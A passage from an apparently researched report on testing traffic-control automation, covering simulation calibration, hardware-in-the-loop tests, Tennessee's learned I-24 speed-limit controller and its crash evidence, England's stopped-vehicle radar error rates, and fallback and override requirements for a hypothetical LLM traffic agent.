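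Other studies also have conflicting results. In FHWA's review, Khattak reports 34% fewer crashes in Pennsylvania, while Tageldin and colleagues found more near-collisions in video of two British Columbia junctions after the installation. *Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Tang et al., 2020) also describes earlier results as mixed and criticises many studies for small samples. On this evidence, an agency should not buy adaptive control as a safety measure. FHWA estimates that the benefits would be about 25 times the costs even with no reduction in crashes, but that assumes less congestion, and congestion did not fall on Neil Street.

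Small samples are hard to avoid. A count of N crashes varies by chance by roughly the square root of N, so it takes about 400 crashes to distinguish a 10% change from chance. The Florida junctions averaged 15 crashes a year each, so six junctions would take more than four years to produce 400, even if the expected number of crashes were known exactly.

### What would carry over to a language-model agent?

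By Knopp's criteria, an LLM agent would be a higher-risk project, because it would bring new software, new interfaces and a technology with little record in traffic control. FHWA's guidance also limits the model documents to products already on the market and calls for a more detailed process when an agency has new software written. But the basic method fits an agent well, and the fallback requirement needs few changes. For an agent that chooses among approved plans, an agency could write:

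- The signal system shall run its time-of-day plan when the agent has not replied within 10 seconds.
- The signal system shall reject any plan that is not on the approved list.
- The signal system shall ignore the agent when an operator orders it to.

A tester can check each line by cutting the connection, sending a false plan number or pressing the override. As with the conflict monitor, the results don't depend on how the model works.

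Errors are harder to catch when the output has the correct form. An agent that loads an approved plan for the wrong side of a stadium is like the detector that miscounts cars but keeps reporting, and none of the three requirements would stop it. The agency could add a requirement based on traffic, such as returning to the timed plan when a queue reaches the next junction, but this would limit the damage only after the queue had formed.

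Testers would also have to repeat their tests, because the model's answers vary. An agent that chooses the wrong plan in 1% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without an error. If it then handled 100 requests a day, it would make about one mistake a day. This calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, and the Champaign concert showed that unusual days can expose faults that ordinary days do not.

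A single acceptance test is even weaker evidence if the system can change afterwards. On Neil Street, the vendor retuned the software more than a year after the state had accepted it, and the state knew how the retuned version performed only because researchers measured it again. An LLM agent could change more often and less visibly. A supplier might replace the model, or an engineer might add a sentence to its instructions or connect a new tool, and any of these could change answers that the agent got right in testing.

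Part 940 might not require a new analysis when a model is updated, because it applies to projects that buy technology and an agency could reasonably treat the update as routine operations. The agency would therefore need a contract that entitles it to notice of every change and time to test it before it takes effect. The traceability matrix would show which tests to repeat. Many of them could run automatically on recorded requests, at far less cost than sending a technician to unplug detectors.

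On/off trials would also work for language-model agents, and an agency could improve on the Champaign design by switching the agent on and off on randomly chosen days over several months. Weather and season would then affect both conditions about equally, and the trial could continue after each update. The agency could measure changes in delay quickly, but changes in crashes would take much longer. By the time six junctions had produced enough crashes to judge, the agency would probably have replaced the model several times, and the crash data would come from a mixture of old versions.

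## What can traffic simulation show about safety?

Crash records accumulate slowly, and FHWA points out that agencies cannot use them to assess a control strategy that nobody has yet used on the road. Agencies therefore try new signal timings on simulated traffic first. Simulation can reveal long queues and, with a real controller attached, show how the equipment handles bad commands. It is much weaker evidence about crashes, because simulated drivers follow rules that normally keep them from crashing.

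### How simulated drivers move

A microsimulation is a traffic model that moves each vehicle separately, usually several times per simulated second. At each step, a car-following rule sets the vehicle's speed from the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and a lane-changing rule determines whether it changes lanes. Vissim, a commercial package common among US state agencies, has ten main car-following parameters for highways. TxDOT's *13.5 Calibration* recommends changing only three of them: the gap between stopped vehicles, the following time, and the extra distance by which a driver lets the gap vary.

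Small changes to these numbers have large effects. The gap that a simulated driver keeps is roughly the standstill gap plus the speed multiplied by the following time. Kentucky recommends a following time of 0.7 to 1.6 seconds, according to the National Academies' *Practices for Operational Traffic Simulation Models* (2025). At 30 m/s (67 mph), with a standstill gap of 2 metres, simulated drivers would keep 23 metres apart at the low end of that range and 50 metres apart at the high end. The road would carry far more traffic with the shorter gap.

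By default, a Vissim driver starts trying to change lanes 656 feet before a turn, which TxDOT warns may be too late. A vehicle that cannot change lanes stops and waits, and the simulator deletes it if it is still stuck after a set time. A real car would stay there, so the simulator can clear a blockage that would keep growing on a real road.

### Matching the model to real traffic

Calibration means adjusting the parameters until the model reproduces measured traffic. For traffic counts, many agencies use the GEH statistic, which has the initials of its inventor, Geoffrey E. Havers:

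GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

M is the modelled flow and C is the counted flow, both in vehicles per hour. If M is 1,100 and C is 1,000, the GEH is √(20,000 / 2,100), or 3.1. A typical rule requires a value below 5 on 85% of road links, so this link would pass. TxDOT requires a value below 3 on state roads, counted per lane, so a single-lane state road with these flows would fail in Texas.

The statistic allows larger percentage errors on quiet roads. If 100 vehicles were counted and the model produced 156, it would still be under 5. A model can also match the counts and get the queues wrong, because an overloaded junction lets through about the same number of vehicles per hour whether ten cars are waiting or a hundred. Agencies therefore compare travel times as well, and often speeds and queues. One common rule requires modelled travel times to be within 15% or one minute of observed times,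 whichever is larger, on at least 85% of routes.

These tolerances are wide compared with the changes that agencies want to detect. In *Signal Controller in the Loop Simulation* (2026), Hurwitz, Jashami and colleagues modelled a 0.93-mile road with five signals in Scappoose, Oregon. The state's protocol allowed an error of one minute in the modelled travel time, although the simulated northbound trip took only about two and a half minutes. The 45 seconds that adaptive control added to a morning trip on Neil Street would fall within that tolerance. Some of the error cancels when an analyst compares two controllers in the same model, but calibration does not show how much.

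Current federal guidance judges models differently. In its 2019 update, FHWA set out to replace subjective criteria with statistical ones based on observed data, and TxDOT lists the GEH statistic only under the earlier 2004 version. The analyst now groups days with similar demand, weather and incidents, and chooses one real day to represent each group. An average day would be misleading, since averaging a day that had a crash with a day that had none produces a medium-sized jam that never happened. The model then has to reproduce the chosen day's travel times or speeds and its bottlenecks, interval by interval, and pass four tests:

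- At least 95% of simulated values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the values observed that day.
- At least two-thirds, including those at the critical times of congestion, lie within one standard deviation.
- The average size of the error is no larger than the average difference between the chosen day and the others in its group.
- The average error with its sign, which reveals a model that is consistently too fast or too slow, is no more than a third of that difference.

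Suppose a trip that started at 7:30 took 30 minutes on the chosen day, and the standard deviation across similar days is 2 minutes. A simulated time of 33 minutes would be inside the wider band (26.1 to 33.9 minutes) but outside the narrower one (28 to 32 minutes).

Few agencies work this way yet. In a National Academies survey of 49 state transport departments, four mainly used the 2019 guidance, six the 2004 version and 19 their own, while 15 decided project by project. Only two reported checking a model against real traffic after construction. The profession therefore has little systematic evidence on whether calibrated models predict the effects of a change accurately. FHWA warns that a model can be less accurate when the future case differs greatly from the conditions used to calibrate it. That could easily happen if an LLM agent diverted traffic onto streets that had never carried it.

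### Research simulators and agency models

Research on learned controllers often uses open-source simulators such as SUMO, a general-purpose microsimulation, and CityFlow. CityFlow's developers designed it to simulate large networks quickly, because reinforcement learning needs very many trial runs. The models used in this research usually differ from an agency's mainly in calibration, not software. A researcher can rank algorithms by running them all on the same artificial traffic, but an agency has to know what will happen on a particular road. A SUMO model that passed the federal tests could serve an agency as well as a Vissim one.

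Signal settings in research can also be unrealistic. *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Zhang, Zachár and colleagues, 2026) set both the minimum green and the yellow to 3 seconds for every phase at a SUMO junction. Both are too short for the 40 mph main road in the earlier example. This did no harm in that project, which tested equipment. But in a study of delay, short yellows would favour a controller that switches often, because each switch would waste less time than on a real road.

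Language-model research relies heavily on simulation. Sabir and colleagues reviewed 42 groups of systems. Of the 14 most capable groups, 13 had been tested no further than a simulation that responds to the system's actions, and there was no substantial evidence about robustness and failures for any of the 42.

### Putting a real controller in the loop

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a traffic simulator to a real roadside controller, which ordinary simulation imitates in software. When a simulated car crosses a detector, an interface reports this to the controller. The controller runs its own timers and chooses the signal display. The interface sends the display back to the simulator, which moves the cars accordingly. This exchange repeats at every time step.

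Comparing an imitated signal controller with a real one can expose errors in the imitation. Hurwitz and colleagues cite a comparison by Stevanovic and colleagues in which the two performed similarly with fixed plans and isolated actuated signals. The results were "significantly different" when the signals used advanced functions such as transition logic, the procedure for moving from one timing plan to another. An LLM agent that chose among approved plans would trigger a transition every time it changed plans, so a test with an imitated controller could give misleading results for one of the agent's most frequent actions.

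A real controller also needs time to carry out a command. Most real-time control algorithms have run only in software, where researchers program the yellow and red themselves. In their SUMO project, Zhang and colleagues connected such algorithms to a commercial controller through software that checks and forwards each command. After forwarding a command, the software drops any others until the controller finishes its yellow and all-red intervals, which took about 5.2 seconds in their tests. If the expected lights do not appear within 10 seconds, or the controller fails to reply five times in a row, the software stops sending commands until another program calls a recovery function. An agent that did not check the lights would act as if a dropped command had worked.

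The forwarding software also has its own table of conflicting phases, modelled on the one in a conflict monitor. The table printed in the paper is inverted, marking as conflicting the eight pairs that may be green together, including all four pairs in the tests. The error is presumably only in the paper, since the tests worked. But the mistake is easy to make, which is a good reason to keep a separate monitor with its own table.

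Testing with a real controller is slow because its timers run in real time. The Oregon team ran 15 models three times each, with two simulated hours per run, which took 90 hours. The cars are still simulated, so using a real controller doesn't correct unrealistic driver behavior or traffic counts.

### Running on live data without control

Simulated detectors normally report traffic immediately and without error, whereas real sensor data can be late, wrong or missing. Engineers can test how a new controller handles such data by running it in shadow mode, in which it receives live data from the road and they record its outputs without acting on them. Zhang and colleagues did this with the speed-limit software on Interstate 24 before giving it control, and revised its safety rules until they were satisfied with its outputs.

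Shadow mode cannot show how traffic would respond to the controller. Suppose an LLM agent recommends a diversion around a crash. Nobody orders the diversion, so the queue keeps growing and the agent may recommend it again a minute later. The log shows that the agent understood real reports and found the right plan, but not whether the diversion would have jammed the other road. A simulation can estimate that, although with artificial traffic. Engineers can also compare the agent's logged choices with those of the operators on duty, but where they differ, the log does not show which would have worked better.

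### Do simulated conflicts predict crashes?

Simulated cars rarely crash, so analysts count near misses instead. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2008) is the manual for a program that reads the paths of simulated vehicles and finds conflicts, in which two vehicles are on a collision course and one has to take evasive action. A common measure is time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. If a car driving at 15 m/s is 20 metres behind one driving at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 20 / (15 − 5), or 2 seconds. Analysts set a threshold, often 1.5 seconds, and count how often the time to collision falls below it.

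The evidence that these counts predict crashes is mixed. Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues, in *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety*, cite a study by Gettman and colleagues that found a significant correlation between simulated conflicts and reported crashes at 83 four-leg junctions with signals. They add that practical experience with the method is limited and that its results do not all agree. FHWA says the correlation holds only "to some degree".

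Even a strong correlation between simulated conflicts and crashes across junctions would not show which of two controllers is safer. Busy junctions tend to have more conflicts and more crashes, so differences in traffic volume could produce much of the correlation. An agency choosing a controller for one junction needs to know whether the controller with fewer simulated conflicts would also have fewer crashes under the same demand, and comparing busy and quiet junctions cannot show this.

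Calibrating a simulator for traffic flow does not ensure that it predicts safety accurately. The National Academies describe work by Song and colleagues, who calibrated two simulators on traffic measures and still found the simulators' safety predictions too inaccurate. Lemcke and colleagues found that Vissim, with its default driver settings, produced fewer conflicts between bicycles and vehicles than observers recorded in the field. Simulation can also overestimate conflicts, especially those involving pedestrians, so analysts cannot simply apply a standard correction.

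A major reason simulated cars rarely crash is that many car-following rules keep each driver far enough back to stop safely. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the first brakes hard. If the second driver reacts in 1 second and brakes equally hard, the car uses up the 20 metres and just avoids a collision. A driver who is looking at a phone and takes 2 seconds would need 40 metres and would crash, but a simulation in which drivers always react in 1 second leaves that crash out.

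Likewise, a yellow that is too short would cause a brief delay instead of a crash in a model where side-street drivers always wait for the junction to clear. Analysts can add distracted drivers and red-light runners, but the number of crashes then depends heavily on how many they add. A rise in simulated conflicts is therefore a good reason to investigate a controller, but finding no rise is poor evidence that the controller is safe.

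### What a language-model agent adds to the test

An ordinary traffic simulation produces data such as flows, speeds and signal states. An LLM agent for incident response also needs the text that a control room would receive. To test its response to a blocked westbound lane, the tester has to close the lane in the simulator and write a matching police report. Other versions of the report could give the wrong direction, leave out the lane, or be contradicted by a caller. If only the text changes between versions, the tester can tell whether a bad decision came from the report or from the traffic. Recorded reports would be a better starting point than invented ones, which are likely to be too tidy.

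Testers should also make the agent's tools fail in some tests. A detector query might return data from ten minutes ago, or the agent might receive confirmation of a command that the controller dropped. A good agent would check the lights or ask an operator, and testers should record whether the agent being tested does so.

A simulator can pause while the model writes its answer, but real traffic would keep moving. During a 20-second reply at a green light, about ten cars could leave each lane of a queue, so the agent's decision would be based on outdated traffic conditions. The tester should measure each reply time and let the simulated traffic run for that long before applying the command.

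Each case also needs many runs. Traffic simulators vary arrivals and driver behaviour with a random seed, the number that starts their random-number generator, and 22 of the agencies in the National Academies survey require results from at least ten seeds. An LLM agent's answers also vary, so each seed needs repeats. Testing twenty incidents, with five versions of the report for each incident, ten seeds for each version and ten repeats for each seed, would take 10,000 runs. At two hours per run, a single hardware setup would need more than two years, so an agency would have to do most of the runs in software and use the real controller only for cases that involve transitions or failed commands. It should also report the results for each incident separately, because an agent that sent traffic towards the crash in all 500 runs of one incident and did well in the other 9,500 would still have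 an overall success rate of 95%.

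## What happened when a learned controller set speed limits on a real highway?

On 8 March 2024, a neural network began setting the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee. Zhang and colleagues, who built it at Vanderbilt University, trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator and describe it as the first controller of its kind on a real highway. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports that it made 70 million decisions in its first year. It warned drivers of queues more reliably than the rule-based program it replaced. Its effect on crashes is much less certain, partly because the best-known crash figure comes mostly from months when other software ran the signs.

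### Training on a road that was not ready

The highway carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day and often has stop-and-go traffic in the morning. Its speed limits appear on 67 overhead gantries, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, about half a mile apart. The limits are meant to slow drivers before they reach the back of a queue.

The team had planned to train the software on data from the road. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), supply problems delayed the signs and radar sensors until June 2023, so the team used a simulator. The simulated road was seven miles long, with eight signs upstream of a busy on-ramp. For the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane arrived on the main road, which was enough to cause a jam. The flow then halved. The team assumed only 5% of drivers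 would obey the signs.

Training rewarded the network for posting high limits when traffic allowed and for lowering them smoothly before a queue, and penalized it for posting high limits in congestion. Every sign uses the same network, so the team could move from eight signs to 34 without retraining. In a simulation of the whole westbound route, traffic flowed better and speeds varied less than under the rule-based program.

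Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, compared traffic data sampled from ten simulated runs and ten real mornings, and found that the real data differed more from the simulated data than the real days differed from each other. The sensors also reported every 30 seconds, whereas the network had trained on one report a minute. The paper calls the network robust to this mismatch because the limits it set seldom broke the operating rules. But a limit can satisfy every rule and still be wrong for the traffic. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026) draws the lesson that agencies should get their sensors working before they start to develop a model.

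Neither Vanderbilt paper describes further training on live traffic. The Tennessee Department of Transportation states that the system "is now learning from real-world scenarios", which is hard to reconcile with the papers. The difference matters for safety because a network that kept learning could start to behave differently from the version engineers had tested.

### A month of tests for every release

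From January 2024 until it took control, the network ran in shadow mode on live data. The team also set up a routine for later changes that uses five separate copies of the software. Programmers debug a new version on live data in a development copy. The version then runs for about a month in a testing copy at Vanderbilt, where engineers watch the speed limits it would have posted. Next, the state runs acceptance tests, connecting the version to SmartWay CS, the control room's traffic management program, and working through a checklist of responses. The version goes into the production copy, which controls the signs, only after these tests. Engineers use a mirror of the production system at Vanderbilt to spot and diagnose faults without touching the live one.

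By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process. Some changed the speed-limit algorithm, and others added functions or data feeds. In Champaign, by contrast, the vendor retuned the signal software after the state had accepted it.

### What the rules do to a speed limit

Every 30 seconds, the software works through the signs in each direction, starting with the last one a driver passes. The network can choose 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each sign.

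US guidance allows the speed limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. The software enforces this with a mask, which removes forbidden options before the network chooses. If the next sign downstream will show 40, the mask removes 60 and 70, leaving 30, 40 and 50. Drivers approaching a queue can therefore see 60, 50, 40 and 30 on successive gantries, so the warning begins about a mile and a half before the 30 sign. Increases have no such limit, so 70 can directly follow 30.

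The remaining rules are safety guards, which change the network's choice afterwards. One keeps the posted limit close to the actual speed of traffic, because the control room wanted limits it could easily explain to drivers. If the network chooses 70 in dense traffic moving at 33 mph, the guard rounds the measured speed up to the next multiple of ten and posts 40. If the network chooses 30 while traffic is moving at 44 mph, rounding up gives 50. But if the next sign downstream shows 30, the 10 mph rule still applies and the guard posts 40. The guard never changes a choice of 40, 50 or 60. Zhang and colleagues accept that it rules out some unusual ways of breaking up traffic waves.

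Another guard caps the controller's chosen speed limit at the legal maximum. Most of the route allows 70 mph, but some sections allow only 65 or 55, so the guard lowers a choice of 70 there to 65 or 55. Operators can also set a lower maximum, for example during roadworks.

The last guard removes brief rises. If three signs in a row would show 30, 60 and 50, drivers would speed up for half a mile and then have to slow down again. The guard replaces the middle limit with the higher of its neighbours, giving 30, 50, 50. A longer rise, such as 30, 60, 50, 40, is allowed. The 2024 paper prints this formula with the lower neighbour instead, which would give 30, 30, 50 and also satisfy the rule.

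As published, the algorithm does not apply the mask again after the cap, which could allow a sharp drop in the speed limit between consecutive signs. Suppose operators cap a work zone at 50 mph when traffic is light. The network chooses 70 for the work-zone sign and the sign before it, which the mask permits. The cap then lowers only the work-zone sign, so drivers would see a drop from 70 to 50.

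To catch such errors, SmartWay CS checks the limits against the constraints a second time before posting them. Because it is a separate program, a bug in Vanderbilt's guards would not automatically disable this check. Its role is roughly that of a conflict monitor for traffic signals, except that it checks commands in the control room rather than the display on the road.

### How often did the network get its way?

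Vanderbilt's usual answer is up to 98% of the time. That figure leaves out the signs with a lower maximum, where the cap overrides the network whenever traffic is light. The 2024 paper counts ten such signs, six westbound and four eastbound. From March to September 2024, the system made 34 million decisions, and the network's choice reached the road unaltered in these shares of them:

| Signs counted | Westbound, all day | Westbound, morning peak | Eastbound, all day | Eastbound, afternoon peak |
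|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signs | 81.3% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Only signs with a 70 mph maximum | 98.4% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

Leaving out the capped signs is reasonable for judging the network, since nobody had trained it on lower maximums. The all-day average still makes the network look better than it does at busy times, because it includes the nights, when the road is clear and 70 is the obvious choice. In the eastbound afternoon peak, when the choice is harder, the guards changed about one decision in seven, mostly to match the speed of traffic.

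These figures also count a choice as unaltered if the mask had already removed the option the network would have preferred, so they don't show how often the network alone would have broken the 10 mph rule. An agency that wanted to know how much it depended on the safeguards would have to log the mask's interventions too.

### Better warnings

The clearest evidence in the network's favour comes from a four-mile stretch where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. Zhang and colleagues used data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 to reconstruct what drivers would have encountered. If a driver's speed fell below 30 mph between two gantries, the previous sign should have shown 30 as the driver passed it. The network's signs did so 88.6% of the time. The rule-based program, which ran in shadow mode on the same data, would have done so 74.4% of the time. False warnings were rare for both, at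 1.6% and 1.7% of all warnings.

The results depended heavily on the measuring instrument. When the researchers scored the network with the same roadside radar data it uses as input, it appeared to give the right warning 98% of the time. The radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, so it misses short slowdowns, and a controller that relies on it cannot warn about them. An agency that checks a controller only against the controller's own sensors will overlook the same errors.

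On average, the network also lowered the limits less than a minute after an unexpected jam began, compared with just over two minutes for the rule-based program.

### Did the signs prevent crashes?

The total number of crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, although the abstract of the 2025 paper reports a 26% fall in the crash rate. In the paper's table, crashes fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, where the nearest sign was active, meaning that it showed less than the maximum speed. They rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5, where the nearest sign was inactive. The abstract's 26% seems to come from adding the 14% fall and the 12% rise together.

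The Tennessee Department of Transportation reports the 14% fall and the 12% rise separately, which is clearer. But the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) has "14 Percent Reduction in Crashes" in its title and omits the rise.

A sensible argument for comparing the two groups is that a sign showing the normal limit gives drivers no warning, so crashes near inactive signs may indicate what would have happened without a warning. Traffic grew by 6.6%, and crashes rose by about 19% and 9% on two nearby highways. An unchanged crash total on Interstate 24 could therefore be a real improvement.

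The comparison is fragile, though. The signs did not exist in the earlier year, so the researchers ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when they would have been active. The apparent benefit would vanish if this method classified about three crashes a month differently from the real sign logs. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploy system-wide data integration and conduct a data quality assessment* (2026) notes that the older radar data did not fully capture conditions before the signs were installed. Chance could also explain the result. The monthly rates amount to about 221 crashes in one year and 190 in the next, a difference of 31, and ordinary random variation could account for about 20 in either direction.

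Above all, the result is not a test of the learned network, because the network controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of the later year, which ran from June 2023 to June 2024.

The state's report also compares each phase of the project with the same dates in 2021 and 2022. While the network was in use, from March to December 2024, crashes fell by 16%, from 1,528 to 1,283, and rear-end crashes fell by 23%. During the preceding rule-based phase, crashes fell by only 1%. The larger drop under the network may not be due to learning, because crashes had fallen by 18% in the first three months after the signs went live, before the state introduced either version of the decision software. The phases also cover different seasons, and this comparison does not adjust for trends on other roads.

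The severe-crash counts do not show clearly whether the road became safer. In the network's phase, fatal crashes fell from 9 to 8, while serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30. The state calculates that the total cost of crashes rose by 14%, or $32 million, and attributes the increase mainly to serious injuries. At the costs the report assigns, three more serious injuries would add about $4 million and one fewer death would save $13 million, so these changes cannot account for the increase.

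The records are also incomplete. Over about five months, the camera system found crashes that were missing from both of the state's databases, and these made up 36% of the combined total. If operators now notice and record more crashes, the official count could rise even as the road gets safer.

#### A separate evaluation

The state also paid for an evaluation by the University of Tennessee. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, used other highways around Nashville to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the speed-limit and lane-closure signs. They found 14.0% fewer rear-end crashes than expected, 10.4% fewer crashes with minor injuries and 3.8% fewer crashes with only property damage. There were 6 fatal crashes before the signs were in use and 7 after, too few to draw a conclusion.

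This is a better design than a simple before-and-after count, and rear-end crashes are the type that queue warnings should prevent. But some of the report's numbers are inconsistent. It gives an 18.1% fall in serious-injury crashes, yet its table shows a rise, with 34 such crashes against 29 expected. A count of 24 would match the percentage, so the 34 may be a misprint. The table's crash counts add up to a 15% fall, but yearly totals elsewhere in the report rise slightly, so the two cannot cover the same crashes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) then presents the 18.1% as a fall in all crashes.

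Estimates of the change in secondary crashes, those caused by an earlier crash, also differ. The Vanderbilt team found that they halved in the first year. Gu and Han, using another method to identify them, counted 97 in the year before and 78 in the year after, a fall of a fifth. Both teams found a decrease, but the 50% figure evidently depends on the method.

Along with improving safety, the system may have increased delays. Gu and Han found that westbound delay per mile during the peak period rose by 41%, and that congestion began earlier and lasted longer. Growing traffic probably caused part of the increase, but they suspect that the system's cautious settings also contributed.

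Gu and Han also estimate a lower economic return, $1.13 for each dollar spent, compared with $4.98 in the state's report. The studies use different periods and discount rates, but the treatment of deaths also makes a large difference. Gu and Han left deaths out, while the state counts one death avoided per year, worth $13.2 million of its $30 million in annual benefits. That change, from 9 deaths to 8, is well within chance. Without it, the state's return would be about $2.80 per dollar.

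Gu and Han evaluated the whole sign system without trying to separate the network's contribution. Variable speed limits have reduced crashes elsewhere, too. The 2024 Vanderbilt paper cites a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports a 22% lower rate of fatal and injury crashes in Virginia. The signs on Interstate 24 might have had much the same effect under the old program.

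Tennessee declined to turn the system off for a comparison because it did not want to deprive drivers of the benefits. It could instead compare the network with the rule-based program by alternating between them weekly, which would keep the signs working throughout.

### How much of this applies to a language model?

The learned controller on Interstate 24 is about as easy to contain as such a controller can be. If testers rounded speeds to the nearest mile per hour, up to 80, and occupancy to the nearest percent, its five inputs would have about 335 million possible combinations, roughly ten times the number of decisions the system made in six months. A computer could check every combination, which it couldn't do for the free text that an LLM agent reads.

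The consequences of an error are also limited. A wrong speed limit can confuse drivers or fail to warn them, but they can still see the traffic ahead. Before 2023 they had no such warning. An agent that closed a lane or sent traffic onto another road could do more damage with one command.

The Tennessee record is therefore better evidence for the design around the controller than for learned control in general. An LLM agent that proposed speed limits could go through the same month of shadow running before each release, and SmartWay CS could check its commands the same way. The mask and the maximum would work unchanged because they apply to a number, whatever produced it.

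The speed-matching guard would need more thought before being used with an LLM agent. Suppose a caller reports a ladder in the road while traffic is still moving at 65 mph. An agent might understand the report and choose 30 before the sensors detected any slowdown, and that early warning would be a good reason to use one. But if the next sign downstream showed 70, the guard would round 65 up and post 70, cancelling the warning. The guard would allow a choice of 40, because Vanderbilt's engineers wrote the rule only for the two extreme speeds, where they expected their own network's choices to differ most from actual traffic speeds. An agency that used a different model with these guards would have to find out where that model makes mistakes and rewrite the guards accordingly.

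## How far is incident response automated, and how are its errors measured?

On England's smart motorways, software warns drivers about a stopped car before anyone in the control room has seen it. A person then has to confirm the obstruction, close the lane and send help. Similarly, agencies in Dallas and San Diego have software recommend diversions and a person order them. The error rates of these systems are easy to misread, because a detector that is almost always right can still produce mostly false alarms.

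### From a stopped car to an open lane

On England's "all lane running" motorways, the former hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane, so a car that loses power and cannot reach an emergency area may stop in front of moving traffic. National Highways, a government-owned company, runs these motorways and monitors them with radar. Its regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), publishes the radar's test results.

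When the car stops, the radar sends an alert to a regional control room. ORR's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) reports that this took 16.2 seconds on average in the 2025 tests. The control room's software shows the alert to an operator and, without waiting for a response, sets "Report of obstruction" on the message signs upstream. The operator then finds the car on a camera, classifies the alert and chooses which lane to close, according to ORR's *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (December 2022). Only the operator sets the red X above a lane that tells drivers to leave it.

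The operator also sends traffic officers, who took 8 minutes 38 seconds on average to arrive in December 2025. They manage the scene until it is clear, but the emergency services take charge if there has been a death, a life-changing injury or a possible crime. Many stops are over before help arrives. ORR's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* reported in 2025 that 76% of the 1,089 stops National Highways analysed lasted five minutes or less. Most of those vehicles were in emergency areas, but when a vehicle stops briefly in a traffic lane, the automatic sign may be the only warning for approaching drivers.

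### How software finds an incident

Older detection methods look for the queue behind a stopped vehicle. The California algorithm, which dates from the 1970s, compares occupancy, the percentage of time that a vehicle is over a detector, at two neighbouring stations. If a crash blocks a lane between them, traffic bunches up at the upstream station and thins out downstream. The algorithm reports an incident when three values all exceed their thresholds:

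U − D

(U − D) / U

(D₀ − D) / D₀

U and D are the current upstream and downstream occupancies, and D₀ is the downstream occupancy two minutes earlier. If U is 40%, D is 10% and D₀ was 20%, the values are 30 percentage points, 0.75 and 0.5. The test on D₀ separates crashes from ordinary bottlenecks. When a road jams at the same on-ramp every morning, U stays well above D for hours, but D hardly changes, so the third value stays near zero.

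Engineers have to tune such thresholds in live traffic. *Operational and Safety Effects of the I–95 Variable Speed Limit System* (Cho, Robartes and Fontaine, 2025) describes Virginia software that lowers speed limits automatically, based on traffic volume, occupancy and speed over 30-second periods. Eight months after it went live, engineers changed several thresholds. For example, they lowered one for occupancy from 22% to 20% so that the software would react sooner as traffic worsened. A lower threshold generally catches more real problems but raises more false alarms.

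A queue-based method also needs enough traffic to form a queue. On a quiet road at night, a car can stand in a lane for minutes without changing the occupancy at any detector. Safety analysis for the all-lane-running design found that the added risk from stopped vehicles occurred off-peak, so National Highways' predecessor began trials of a system to detect these vehicles.

The radar tracks each moving vehicle and raises an alert when one stops inside a zone that engineers have marked as a traffic lane or an emergency area, even if no queue has formed. Cars in queues stop often, so the system suppresses radar alerts when traffic is moving at 40 mph or less. Other roadside detectors then identify the congestion and lower the speed limits automatically.

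National Highways has also tried software that finds stopped vehicles in recorded camera footage, at first to speed up its tests of the radar. In the United States, Iowa and Missouri use machine learning to detect incidents, according to the National Academies' *Implementing and Leveraging Machine Learning at State Departments of Transportation* (2024).

### What the error rates measure

The detection rate is the share of real incidents that the system reports. In the 2025 tests, reviewers watched 24 hours of camera footage from each of 25 stretches of motorway and found 926 stops. The radar had detected 786 of them, or 85%. The time to detect is the time between the vehicle stopping and the alert, and its average covers only the stops the radar detected.

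Two very different measures of false alarms are common. The false-alarm rate is the share of tests on a clear road that wrongly report an incident. The false discovery rate is the share of alerts that are wrong. England's 15% limit applies to the false discovery rate, which National Highways called the "false detection rate" until 2024.

Suppose a highway has 200 detector stations and software tests each one every 30 seconds. That makes 2,880 tests per station per day, or 576,000 in total. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 576 false alarms a day, or one every two and a half minutes. If there are 20 real incidents that day and the software detects 17, about 97% of its alarms are false. The base rate of incidents is so low that almost every test takes place on a clear road, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real detections.

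If the software raised 17 correct alerts a day, it could raise only 2 false alarms and still meet England's limit. That is one false alarm per 288,000 tests. Designers can get closer to that rate by requiring two positive tests in a row. If errors were independent, this would cut the rate to one in a million, or roughly one false alarm every two days. The real gain is smaller because a broken detector tends to repeat its error. Requiring a second test also delays every detection by 30 seconds.

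### England's stopped-vehicle record

The radar failed all three national requirements at first and has met them since 2023:

| | Required | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | At least 80% | 67.5% | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| False discovery rate | Below 15% | 74.8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Average time to detect | 20 s at most | 47.6 s | 12.2 s | 12.9 s | 16.2 s |

Each false alert in 2022 automatically told drivers about an obstruction. ORR warned that the false alerts could reduce drivers' and operators' confidence in the system and lead operators to miss real alerts.

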